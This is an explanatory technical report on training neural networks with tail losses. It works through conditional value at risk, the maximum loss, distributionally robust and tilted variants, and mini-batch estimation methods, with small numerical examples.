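# Conditional value at risk and min-max losses for training neural networks on their worst-fitted data points

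## What the average loss hides and what tail losses measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct answers for the examples in a training set. Developers guide training with a loss, a number that is low when the outputs are good and high when they are bad. The usual loss is an average over the training set, which can be low even when the outputs for a few examples are badly wrong. Tail losses, chiefly conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the maximum loss, focus training on those few examples instead.

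*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) separates two choices in designing a loss. The first is the individual loss, which scores the network on one example. The second is the aggregate loss, which combines the individual losses into a single number for the dataset.

The individual loss depends on the task. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, developers often use the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a network that sorts images into classes, they usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 2% gives a loss of about 4.

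For the aggregate loss, nearly everyone takes the mean. With n examples and individual losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the average loss is

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i ,$$

and minimizing it goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). The choice is so common that earlier surveys of loss functions, as Hu and colleagues observe, compared individual losses only and took the averaging for granted.

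Developers have good reasons to train on the average loss. A randomly picked example gives, on average, the right direction in which to change the weights, so a developer can train on a handful of examples at a time instead of processing the whole dataset for each step. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) point out in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that the maximum loss lacks this property. For a fixed network, the average over a random sample is also an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new examples from the same source, but it doesn't show how the losses are spread around it.

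### Ten losses

Suppose a network has the following losses on ten examples, sorted from best to worst:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8, 4.0

The ten losses add up to 8.0, so the average loss is 0.8. No example has a loss near 0.8. Eight have losses of 0.6 or below, and the other two have losses far above the average. If these are losses of an image classifier, the network gave the correct class a probability of about 55% or more in eight cases, about 17% in the ninth and less than 2% in the tenth.

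Now take a second network with these losses:

0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1

These also add up to 8.0, so ERM ranks the two networks as equals. The first network is better on a typical example, with a median loss of 0.3 against 0.8, but much worse on its worst examples. Which one a developer should prefer depends on how serious a loss of 4.0 is once the network is in use, and the average doesn't measure that.

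### Value at risk, CVaR and the maximum loss

The tail fraction, written α, is the share of all examples that we count as the worst-fitted tail. With ten examples and α = 0.2, the tail consists of the two worst-fitted examples.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss threshold that separates the worst α of the examples from the rest. In the first network, any threshold between 0.6 and 1.8 would separate the worst two examples from the other eight, so the definition needs a rule for choosing one value. Under the definition Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) give in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, the VaR here is the smallest value that at least 80% of the losses do not exceed, which is 0.6. They call the upper end of the gap, 1.8, the "upper" VaR.

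CVaR is the average loss over the tail, the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. For the first network at α = 0.2, it is (1.8 + 4.0) / 2 = 2.9. The maximum loss is the loss of the worst-fitted example, here 4.0. CVaR equals the average loss at α = 1, where the tail is the whole dataset, and equals the maximum loss when α is so small that the tail holds only one example.

| Measure | First network | Second network |
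|---|---|---|
| Average loss (CVaR at α = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| VaR at α = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 |
| Maximum loss (CVaR at α = 0.1) | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The VaR row would mislead anyone worried about bad failures, because the first network has the lower VaR but a far worse tail. VaR is the threshold where the tail begins, and it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond that threshold are. If the first network's worst loss rose from 4.0 to 40, its VaR would stay at 0.6, while its CVaR would rise from 2.9 to 20.9. Rockafellar and Uryasev called this a very serious shortcoming, because VaR cannot distinguish losses slightly worse than the threshold from overwhelming ones.

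CVaR also hides differences between losses, though less than the overall average does, because it is an average over the tail. Two tail losses of 2.9 each give the same CVaR as losses of 1.8 and 4.0. The maximum loss distinguishes these two cases, but it depends only on the largest loss, so a network with a loss of 4.0 on one example and 0.1 on the other nine gets the same score as a network with a loss of 4.0 on all ten.

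One technical point matters when the dataset is small. Textbook definitions often give CVaR as the expected loss on condition that the loss is at least the VaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L \mid L \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha\,].$$

That is correct for a continuous distribution of losses. It fails on the ten losses because three of them (0.6, 1.8 and 4.0) are at least 0.6, and their mean is 2.13. The 2002 definition averages over exactly the share α, counting part of an example where necessary. At α = 0.15 the tail is one and a half examples, so the loss of 4.0 counts in full and the loss of 1.8 counts by half, which gives (4.0 + 0.9) / 1.5, or about 3.27. The two definitions hardly differ in a dataset of a million examples with few ties, but they can differ more in a batch of 64 examples with α = 0.05, where the tail is 3.2 examples long.

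### Notation and names

Papers use α for different quantities, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a result. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) use α for the tail fraction, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. In the founding paper on minimizing CVaR, *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) use β for the confidence level, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and α for the loss threshold. Their 2002 paper uses α for the confidence level. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026) do the same in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, so they divide by 1 − α where Curi and colleagues divide by α.

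From here on, α always means the tail fraction. Where a paper uses the confidence level instead, this report converts its figures, so a CVaR "at level 0.95" becomes a CVaR at α = 0.05. In the original papers, a value close to 1 in a discussion of rare, extreme losses is almost certainly a confidence level.

*Novelty detection on path space* (2025) lists superquantile, expected shortfall and average value-at-risk as synonyms for CVaR. In machine learning, CVaR also appears as the average top-k loss, the mean of the k largest losses in a dataset. For n examples, this equals the CVaR at α when k = αn.

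### Where the idea came from

CVaR comes from finance. By the end of the 1990s, VaR was a standard measure of how much a portfolio might lose, and regulators had written it into their rules. But VaR doesn't measure the size of losses in the far tail, and it has two other problems. The VaR of two portfolios held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, so it can penalize spreading risk. VaR is also hard to minimize because, as a function of the portfolio, it can have many local minima where a search gets stuck.

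Rockafellar and Uryasev offered CVaR as the better target and, more importantly, found a practical way to minimize it. Their formula gives the CVaR without first calculating the VaR, and with a finite set of scenarios the portfolio problem reduces to linear programming, which standard software handles well. Since CVaR is never smaller than VaR, a portfolio with a low CVaR also has a low VaR. They noted that the method would also work outside finance. Their second paper extended the theory to losses whose distribution has jumps, as it does for any finite dataset.

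Some earlier machine learning methods also concentrate on the worst examples, though they were described in other terms. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Its strict, "hard" form requires every training example to be on the correct side and at some distance from the boundary. AdaBoost, introduced in 1995, trains a sequence of simple classifiers, raises the weight of the examples that the latest one got wrong, and combines the votes of all the classifiers. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler classify both as methods that aim to minimize the maximum loss.

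The ν-support vector machine, a softer variant of the support vector machine introduced in 2000, has a parameter ν that roughly sets the fraction of examples that determine the boundary. In 2008, Takeda and Sugiyama showed in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization* that training such a classifier amounts to minimizing a CVaR. Grechuk and colleagues credit the ν-support vector machine with making it clear that objectives other than the expected loss matter in machine learning.

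In 2016 Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argued for minimizing the maximum loss and trained an image-processing neural network of about 710,000 weights this way. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a compromise between the mean and the maximum, which is to minimize the average of the k largest losses. The paper illustrated this with 200 synthetic points in a plane, which a straight line had to divide into two classes. The line that minimized the average loss fitted the large clusters well but a small one poorly. Outliers, which are points far from the rest of their class, skewed the line that minimized the maximum loss. Minimizing the average of the ten largest losses (α = 0.05) gave a line closer to the best possible one. This synthetic example shows that the effect exists but is little evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

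Fan and colleagues did not mention CVaR. Curi and colleagues later pointed out that their loss is the same as CVaR on a finite dataset, and that the optimization method was already in the finance literature. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) replaces the mean loss of a support vector classifier with CVaR to protect examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

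### Rare cases in systems where errors matter

Engineers already treat the tail as the main concern in fields such as power systems, aerospace design and autonomous systems, where a design that works well on average but occasionally fails badly is a bad design. Networks trained by ERM are poorly suited to these fields because, as Curi and colleagues describe it, ERM allows occasional large losses on difficult examples in return for good average performance.

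Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler consider a network that must decide whether a small crop of a photograph shows a face. Most crops are easy because they show either an oval with eyes, a nose and a mouth or something plainly different, such as a patch of wall. A few are harder, such as a watermelon, which has the oval shape and may have marks that resemble eyes, so only the missing nose and mouth distinguish it from a face. Rare cases can also come from how a company gathers its data. For example, a smartphone maker may collect its photographs on one continent and sell its phones on another.

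Suppose that such rare cases make up 0.5% of the training set and that the detector has an average error rate of 1%. The detector could then be wrong on every rare case, and those would be only half of its errors. If rare cases make up a share λ of the data and the average error rate is ε, the error rate on the rare cases can be as high as ε/λ. A developer who tracks only the average error rate would have to reduce it to 0.05% to guarantee that the detector is wrong on at most a tenth of the rare cases. If the detector decides whether a machine stops for a person, the remaining errors may repeatedly affect the same kinds of people.

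The CVaR at α is the average loss over the worst-fitted share α of the dataset, so no group that makes up at least that share can have a higher average loss. A low CVaR at α = 0.005 therefore means that the average loss on the rare faces in the example is also low, and the developer does not need to identify those photographs in advance. A low maximum loss means that the loss is low on every photograph.

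Both guarantees cover only the examples in the dataset. If the training photographs include no watermelon, no choice of α will put one in the tail. A tiny loss on every training photograph also does not bound the loss on an image between two of them.

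## How CVaR and the maximum loss weight each data point

The average loss, CVaR and the maximum loss are all weighted sums of the individual losses. With n examples, the average gives every example a weight of 1/n, and the maximum loss gives the worst-fitted example a weight of 1 and the others zero. CVaR at tail fraction α gives each of the αn examples with the largest losses a weight of 1/(αn) and the others zero. The weights determine how much each example influences the network during training. For CVaR and the maximum loss, they can change with every update to the network, because the update can change which examples have the largest losses.

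### Three formulas for CVaR

Papers write CVaR in three ways, and Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, give all three for a finite dataset. The sorted form follows the definition directly. Sort the losses so that ℓ₍₁₎ is the largest, and average the first αn of them:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n}\ell_{(i)} .$$

The threshold form needs no sorting. Pick a number t, add up the amounts by which losses exceed t, divide by αn and add t. CVaR is the smallest result that any t can give:

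$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i - t,\,0)\right\}.$$

Fan and colleagues point out that this amounts to subtracting t from each loss and replacing any negative result with zero. An example that the network already fits well then contributes nothing.

The adversary form imagines an opponent who sees all the losses and chooses example weights q₁ to qₙ to make the weighted sum as large as possible. The weights must sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/(αn):

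$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1,\;\; 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

Training against this opponent has a min-max objective, in which the network minimizes a loss that the opponent maximizes. It is also a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution in a set around the training distribution.

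The ten losses from the previous section (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 4.0) had a CVaR of 2.9 at α = 0.2. Here αn is 2, so the adversary may put a weight of at most 0.5 on any example. The best choice is 0.5 on the loss of 4.0 and 0.5 on the loss of 1.8, which gives 2.9 again. The threshold form gives the following values:

| t | Total excess over t | t + half the total excess |
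|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The minimum is 2.9, and every t from 0.6 to 1.8 reaches it. Raising t slightly increases the first term and reduces the excess of each loss above t by the same amount. When exactly two losses are above t, half of their combined reduction equals the increase, so the result stays the same. When more than two are above t, the result falls as t rises, and when fewer than two are above, it grows. The minimum is therefore at the thresholds that separate the worst two examples from the rest, so minimizing over t also finds the VaR.

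### Why they agree

The sorted and adversary forms agree because the adversary's best strategy is greedy. Weight raises the weighted sum most when placed on the largest loss, so the adversary gives that example as much as the cap allows, then does the same for the next largest, until the weights sum to 1. When αn is a whole number, each of the αn worst examples gets weight 1/(αn), and the weighted sum is their average loss. Laguel and colleagues note that this is the fractional knapsack problem, a standard exercise in which one fills a bag with the most valuable goods first.

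To connect the threshold form, take any weights q that the adversary may use and any threshold t. Because the weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_{i} q_i\,\ell_i \;=\; t+\sum_{i} q_i(\ell_i-t)\;\le\; t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i}\max(\ell_i-t,\,0).$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side replaces every negative difference with zero and raises the weight on every positive difference to the cap. So for every t, the adversary's weighted loss is at most the value of the threshold formula. The two sides are equal when every example above t has the maximum weight and every example below t has none. The greedy weights meet this condition when t is the VaR. The adversary's maximum, the minimum of the threshold formula over t, and the average of the tail are therefore equal.

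The argument still works when αn is not a whole number, as with the CVaR of 3.27 at α = 0.15. The cap there is 2/3, so the adversary puts 2/3 on the loss of 4.0 and the remaining 1/3 on the loss of 1.8. In the threshold form, t = 1.8 gives the same result. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the general formula with k as αn rounded down:

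$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{(i)}+\left(1-\frac{k}{\alpha n}\right)\ell_{(k+1)} .$$

Some methods avoid a fractional number of examples in the tail. Curi and colleagues round αn down to a whole number, so for 64 examples at α = 0.05, they would use a tail of 3 examples instead of 3.2 and cap each example's weight at 0.33 instead of 0.31.

The cap also explains why CVaR equals the average loss at α = 1 and the maximum loss at α = 1/n. At α = 1 the cap is 1/n, and n weights of at most 1/n can sum to 1 only if they are all equal. At α = 1/n the cap is 1, so the adversary puts all the weight on the worst example. Reducing α further has no effect, because no weight can exceed 1. With 1,000 examples, CVaR equals the maximum loss for every α of 0.001 or less.

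### The gradient

Training adjusts a network by following the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each of the network's weights changes. The threshold form gives the gradient of CVaR almost immediately. If an example's loss is above t, a small change in the network changes its excess by exactly as much as its loss. If its loss is below t, the excess stays at zero. The best t may also move, but the formula is flat in t at its minimum, so a small movement of t has no effect to first order. With t at the VaR and no ties there, this gives, for a whole αn,

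$$\nabla\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i:\,\ell_i>t}\nabla\ell_i .$$

In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, the gradient is half the gradient of the 4.0 loss plus half that of the 1.8 loss. The average loss would give each a weight of 0.1. CVaR multiplies the weight of tail examples by 1/α, here 5, and gives the other eight zero weight. When αn is not a whole number, the example at the threshold gets the leftover weight, as the 1.8 loss did at α = 0.15.

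Weighting examples that tie at the threshold requires a rule. At α = 0.5 the tail has five places. The losses of 4.0, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.4 fill four, and two examples with losses of 0.3 tie for the fifth. CVaR has a kink at such a tie, so it has no single gradient there. Laguel and colleagues prove that the tied examples may share the remaining weight in any proportion, provided none exceeds the cap. The formula in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) splits that weight evenly between equally likely examples, which gives each of the two a weight of 0.1 here.

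*Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) gives a few lines of code that compute the losses, sort them, multiply them by a fixed list of weights and add up the results. Standard software then computes the gradient automatically. The result is exact on the full dataset, but a small random batch gives a biased estimate of it.

The cap limits how far any one example can move the result. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that if all losses lie between 0 and B, changing one record changes the CVaR of the dataset by at most B/(αn), or by at most B if αn is below 1. With 10,000 records and α = 0.01, one record can move CVaR by up to B/100, compared with B/10,000 for the average loss. This matters for differential privacy, a standard that requires a trained model to reveal almost nothing about any single record. Developers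 usually meet it by adding random noise in proportion to one record's possible influence, which is up to 1/α times as large under CVaR as under the average loss.

### Fitting one number to five targets

A model with one parameter, c, illustrates how this weighting changes the result of training. The model predicts c for all five examples, whose targets are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Under squared loss, the first four examples each have a loss of c² and the fifth has a loss of (10 − c)².

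The average loss is [4c² + (10 − c)²]/5. Its slope is (10c − 20)/5, which is zero at c = 2, the mean of the targets.

At α = 0.8 the tail holds four examples. When c is below 5, the target of 10 has the largest loss, so the tail consists of that example and three of the four zeros. CVaR is then [3c² + (10 − c)²]/4, with a slope of (8c − 20)/4, so the minimum is at c = 2.5. At α = 0.6 the tail holds the target of 10 and two zeros. CVaR is [2c² + (10 − c)²]/3, with a slope of (6c − 20)/3, so the minimum is at c = 3.33. Above c = 5 the zeros have the larger losses, and in both cases CVaR is c², which grows with c, so no value of c above 5 gives a lower CVaR.

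The maximum loss is the larger of c² and (10 − c)². The two are equal at c = 5, and moving c in either direction increases one of them, so the maximum loss is smallest at c = 5.

| Training loss | Prediction c | Loss on each 0 | Loss on the 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 1) | 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| CVaR at α = 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 16.25 |
| CVaR at α = 0.6 | 3.33 | 11.11 | 44.44 | 17.78 |
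| Maximum (α = 0.2) | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Going from the average to CVaR at α = 0.8 reduces the worst loss by 7.75 and increases the average by only 0.25. Going from α = 0.6 to the maximum reduces the worst loss by 19.44 and increases the average by 7.22. If the target of 10 is a typing error, however, the tail losses pull the prediction towards a wrong value.

In the first three rows, c is the weighted mean of the targets, with a weight of 1/(αn) on the 10. That makes c equal to 2/α, which reaches 5 at α = 0.4. Smaller values of α leave c at 5, because moving past 5 would make the zeros the worst-fitted examples and shift the weight to them. At c = 5 all five losses are equal, and the pulls balance if the 10 has half the weight and the four zeros share the other half. So even minimizing the maximum loss leads to a prediction that fits several examples equally badly, rather than one that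 fits only the hardest example.

Laguel and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in a slightly larger toy problem. They generated 80% of the points around one quadratic curve and 20% around another, then fitted a single quadratic to all of them, once minimizing the average squared loss and once minimizing CVaR at α = 0.1. Under CVaR, the 95th percentile of the absolute errors fell from 24.00 to 17.83 and the 90th percentile from 17.29 to 15.93, but the mean error rose from 7.23 to 10.62 and the 80th percentile from 9.73 to 13.94. The CVaR fit was therefore worse for most points and better only in roughly the worst tenth.

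### Softer weightings

CVaR gives each example either full weight or none. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, the losses of 1.8 and 4.0 have the same weight, and the loss of 0.6 has none. If the loss of 0.6 rose to just above 1.8, that example would get full weight and the one with a loss of 1.8 would get none. Several other loss functions also emphasize badly fitted examples but change the weights more gradually.

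One is the exponentially tilted loss, also known as log-sum-exp. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, studied it as a general replacement for the average loss. With a tilt γ above zero, the loss and its example weights are

$$L_\gamma=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\gamma \ell_i}\right),\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\gamma\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\ell_j}} .$$

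The tilted loss approaches the average loss as γ approaches zero and the maximum loss as γ grows without limit. At any finite γ, every example keeps some weight. The tilted loss also has an adversary form, with no cap on the weights but a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is 1/γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the ten losses at γ = 0.5, the adversary's weighted loss is 1.92 and the penalty is 0.63, so the tilted loss is 1.29.

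The chi-square DRO loss uses a different price. Levy and colleagues define it as

$$L_{\chi^2}=\max_q\left\{\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i-\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n(nq_i-1)^2\right\},$$

where the weights again sum to 1 and λ sets how expensive it is to depart from equal weights. The best weights are proportional to each loss's excess over a threshold η:

$$q_i=\frac{\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)}{n\lambda},$$

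with η chosen so that they sum to 1. CVaR uses a threshold only to decide which examples count, but here an example twice as far above the threshold gets twice the weight. When λ is large enough that no example drops out, the loss equals the average plus the variance of the losses divided by 2λ. For the ten losses at λ = 1 that is 0.80 + 0.68 = 1.48. At λ = 0.5 the seven best-fitted examples drop out, and the other three have weights of 0.71, 0.27 and 0.03.

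Spectral risks assign weights by rank. They multiply the sorted losses by a fixed list of weights that sum to 1 and never decrease from the best-fitted example to the worst. Mehta and colleagues explain that the ordering keeps the combined loss convex, or bowl-shaped, whenever the individual losses are. CVaR is a spectral risk whose weights jump from zero to 1/(αn). Another is the extremile, the expected value of the largest of r losses drawn at random from the dataset. Counting i from the best-fitted example, its weights are

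$$\sigma_i=\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^r-\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^r .$$

With ten examples and r = 5, the worst example has a weight of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, which is the probability of drawing it at least once in five draws. Every spectral risk is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. For example, a developer who doesn't want to ignore the easy examples can use half the average loss plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2. This gives each of the worst two examples a weight of 0.30 and each of the others 0.05.

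The table compares the weights under settings that put a similar weight (0.39 to 0.50) on the worst example. Where two examples have equal losses, the row gives their combined weight.

| Individual loss | Average | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Tilted, γ = 0.5 | Chi-square, λ = 1 | Extremile, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
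| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 (two) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 (two) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 (two) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The tilted loss weights the easy examples most like the average does, and still gives the six best-fitted ones about a third of the weight. The extremile gives almost no weight to the four best-fitted examples.

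The methods differ more if the worst loss rises from 4.0 to 40. The CVaR and extremile weights stay the same, because they depend only on rank. The tilted loss and the chi-square loss both move almost all the weight to that one example. Levy and colleagues also study a version of the chi-square loss that limits the distance from equal weights instead of penalizing it. With the limit set to reproduce the weights in the table, the worst example's weight rises only from 0.42 to 0.45. A developer who expects a few enormous losses therefore has a reason to prefer a cap, a distance limit or rank-based weights.

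Levy and colleagues smooth CVaR by keeping the cap of 1/(αn) on each weight and adding a penalty of λ times the weights' Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform. For the ten losses at α = 0.2 and λ = 1, the worst two examples have weights of 0.50 and 0.18, and the other eight share the rest. At λ = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly those of CVaR. The smoothed value is never above CVaR and is at most λ log(1/α) below it, which is 0.16 at λ = 0.1. Smoothing removes the kinks in CVaR, so the weights change continuously as the network changes.

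*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses an entropy-smoothed CVaR to train models whose predictions feed into an optimization problem. The loss is the regret, which is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best possible one. The method changes the usual training procedure only by rescaling each example's gradient according to how much the example contributes to the tail.

### What CVaR protects against

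The cap of 1/(αn) is 1/α times the ordinary weight of 1/n, so the adversary can make any example up to 1/α times as frequent as it is in the dataset, and can make other examples rarer or remove them. CVaR is the highest average loss that any such reweighting can produce. If the network is later used on the same examples in different proportions, and none is more than 1/α times as frequent as before, its average loss will be at most the CVaR, even if nobody predicted the new proportions.

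Suppose that 2% of a phone maker's training photographs come from a continent where it later sells many phones. At α = 0.05 the adversary can make each photograph up to 20 times as frequent, so photographs from that continent can make up at most 40% of the mix. The average loss is no higher than the CVaR for any mix within the 20-times limit. If 60% of photographs come from that continent once the phones are in use, the average loss can exceed the CVaR. For the ten losses, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.9, and the average loss is no higher than this for any mix in which no example has a share above 50%. If the worst example makes up 80% of cases and the other nine share the rest equally, the average loss is 3.29.

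The protection also applies only to changes in how often each example appears. The adversary chooses only the weight of each example in the dataset, so it can't add a photograph, rotate one, make it darker or change its label. A network can have a low CVaR and still fail under all of these changes. The guarantee extends to new photographs from the same continent only as far as the dataset represents them. For a finite set of candidate models, Curi and colleagues bound the gap between the CVaR on the dataset and the CVaR on the distribution the data came from. Their bound is 1/α times as large as the one for the average loss, so a smaller tail needs more data.

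Within these limits the guarantee is often pessimistic. Real-world changes tend to affect whole groups, such as all photographs from one continent, but the adversary can pick the worst examples from every group at once. Developers can narrow the protection by letting the adversary reweight groups instead of single examples. Laguel and colleagues did this by treating their two-curve data as coming from five phone users, four with data on the first curve and one with data on the second. They let the adversary multiply each user's share by up to five. Because the five users have equal shares, the adversary can put all the weight on one user, so the loss is the maximum of the five users' average losses.

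The average absolute error for the fifth user was 17.76 under ordinary least squares, 13.62 under CVaR over single points and 11.46 when the adversary reweighted users. For the other four users, it was 4.59, 9.88 and 10.87, respectively. Reweighting users came closest to equal errors, but unlike CVaR over single points, it required knowing which user each point belonged to.

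## Minimizing a tail loss with mini-batches

Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws a small random batch of examples (a mini-batch), computes the gradient of the loss on that batch and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the distance. SGD suits the average loss because every example in the batch contributes to the gradient, and the batch's gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the whole training set.

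CVaR is harder to minimize with mini-batches because most examples contribute no gradient. Suppose that α = 0.01 and that the threshold t is at the VaR. Only examples with losses above t have a gradient, so 99% of randomly drawn examples contribute nothing. A batch of 64 contains no example from the worst 1% about 53% of the time, and the step then leaves the network unchanged. Another 34% of batches contain exactly one such example. The gradient of each tail example has a weight of 1/(0.01 × 64), or about 1.56, which is 100 times its weight of 1/64 under the average loss. The steps that do change the network therefore usually depend on only one or two heavily weighted examples. Larger batches help, but a batch of 256 still contains no tail examples about 8% of the time.

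These gradients are right on average, but their variance is high. If all examples have gradients of similar length, the mean squared length of a gradient estimated from one example is 1/α times as large as under the average loss. A lower learning rate can keep training stable, but training then takes more steps. Curi and colleagues attribute the problem to SGD drawing examples uniformly when CVaR depends on a distribution concentrated in the tail.

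The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the VaR, which changes with every update. Finding it exactly would require the losses of the whole dataset. A shortcut is to compute the CVaR of each batch separately, which gives every batch a gradient but underestimates the dataset's CVaR on average. For example, the ten losses from the earlier sections have a CVaR of 2.9 at α = 0.2. If we draw batches of five from them with replacement, the tail of each batch holds one example, so the batch's CVaR is its largest loss. The average over all possible batches is only 2.27, because 33% of batches contain neither the 4.0 nor the 1.8.

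The error always has this direction because we minimize the threshold formula over t. For the full dataset, we choose one t for all the examples, but with mini-batches we choose the best t for each batch. So the average of the batch minimums can't exceed the minimum for the whole dataset.

### Learning the threshold

One remedy is to treat t as an extra parameter and train it along with the network. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, do this by applying the threshold formula to one example at a time, which gives what is often called the truncated loss:

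$$f(t)=t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\ell-t,\,0).$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch and compute the loss of each example.
2. Multiply the gradient of every loss above t by 1/α, set the other gradients to zero, and average over the batch.
3. Use the result to update the network's weights.
4. Update t. Each example below t pushes it down by one unit, and each example above t pushes it up by 1/α − 1 units.

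At α = 0.01, each example above the threshold t pushes it up by 99 units, and each example below pushes it down by 1. These pushes balance when one example in a hundred is above t, so t tends towards the VaR. The method needs no sorting or pass over the full dataset, and its gradient is unbiased for the network and the threshold together. It doesn't reduce the variance, because most examples still contribute nothing to the network's gradient and the contributions of the others are still multiplied by 1/α.

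Soma and Yoshida also smooth the kink at the threshold by replacing max(s, 0) with ε log(1 + e^(s/ε)), where ε sets the amount of smoothing. An example exactly at the threshold then gets half the full gradient, and one slightly below it gets less than half. The gradients are still multiplied by 1/α.

For convex losses, they prove that after n examples the CVaR on new data is within a multiple of 1/√n of the lowest possible value. The multiple grows roughly as 1/α, so a tail one tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee. Their theorem for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, is much weaker. It shows that the learned threshold becomes nearly right for the network that training found, so the truncated loss is close to that network's CVaR, but it doesn't guarantee that this CVaR is low.

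In their experiments with linear models, the learned threshold gave a much lower CVaR than training on the average loss, and a slightly lower one than using the CVaR of each batch. They used batches of 512 and reported CVaR at α = 0.05 and 0.1. Such a batch contains about 26 tail examples on average at α = 0.05 and 51 at α = 0.1, compared with 0.64 for a batch of 64 at α = 0.01, so these tests avoided the most severe variance.

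### Using the CVaR of each batch

Levy and colleagues accept the bias of the batch CVaR and measure how much it matters. Each step sorts the losses in the batch, gives the worst examples the CVaR weights and follows the resulting gradient. When α times the batch size is below 1, only the worst example in the batch gets any weight. With a batch of 64 at α = 0.01, this example is from the true worst 1% only 47% of the time. The method then effectively minimizes a softer tail loss that still gives weight to examples outside the tail. With a batch of one, it minimizes the average loss.

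If all losses lie between 0 and B, the batch CVaR is too low on average by at most a constant times B/√(αb), where b is the batch size. The variance of its gradient is at most a constant times G²/(αb), where G is an upper bound on the norm of each example's gradient. Both bounds depend on αb, the expected number of tail examples in the batch. At α = 0.01, reducing 1/√(αb) to 0.1 requires a batch of 10,000, with an expected 100 tail examples. If the losses have no large gaps around the threshold, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/b.

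A correction called multilevel Monte Carlo can imitate a very large batch at a much lower average cost. It works as follows:

1. Compute the CVaR gradient on a small batch, for example one of 10.
2. Draw a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a fixed maximum.
3. Draw a batch of 10 × 2^J examples and compute its CVaR gradient. Subtract the average of the CVaR gradients of its two halves.
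4. Divide this difference by the probability of having drawn J, and add it to the gradient from the small batch.

The difference in the third part estimates how the gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability of J compensates for how rarely high levels occur. On average, the corrections add up to the change from the small batch to the largest one. With a maximum level of 10, the gradient estimate has the same mean as one from a batch of 10,240 examples but uses 110 examples per step on average.

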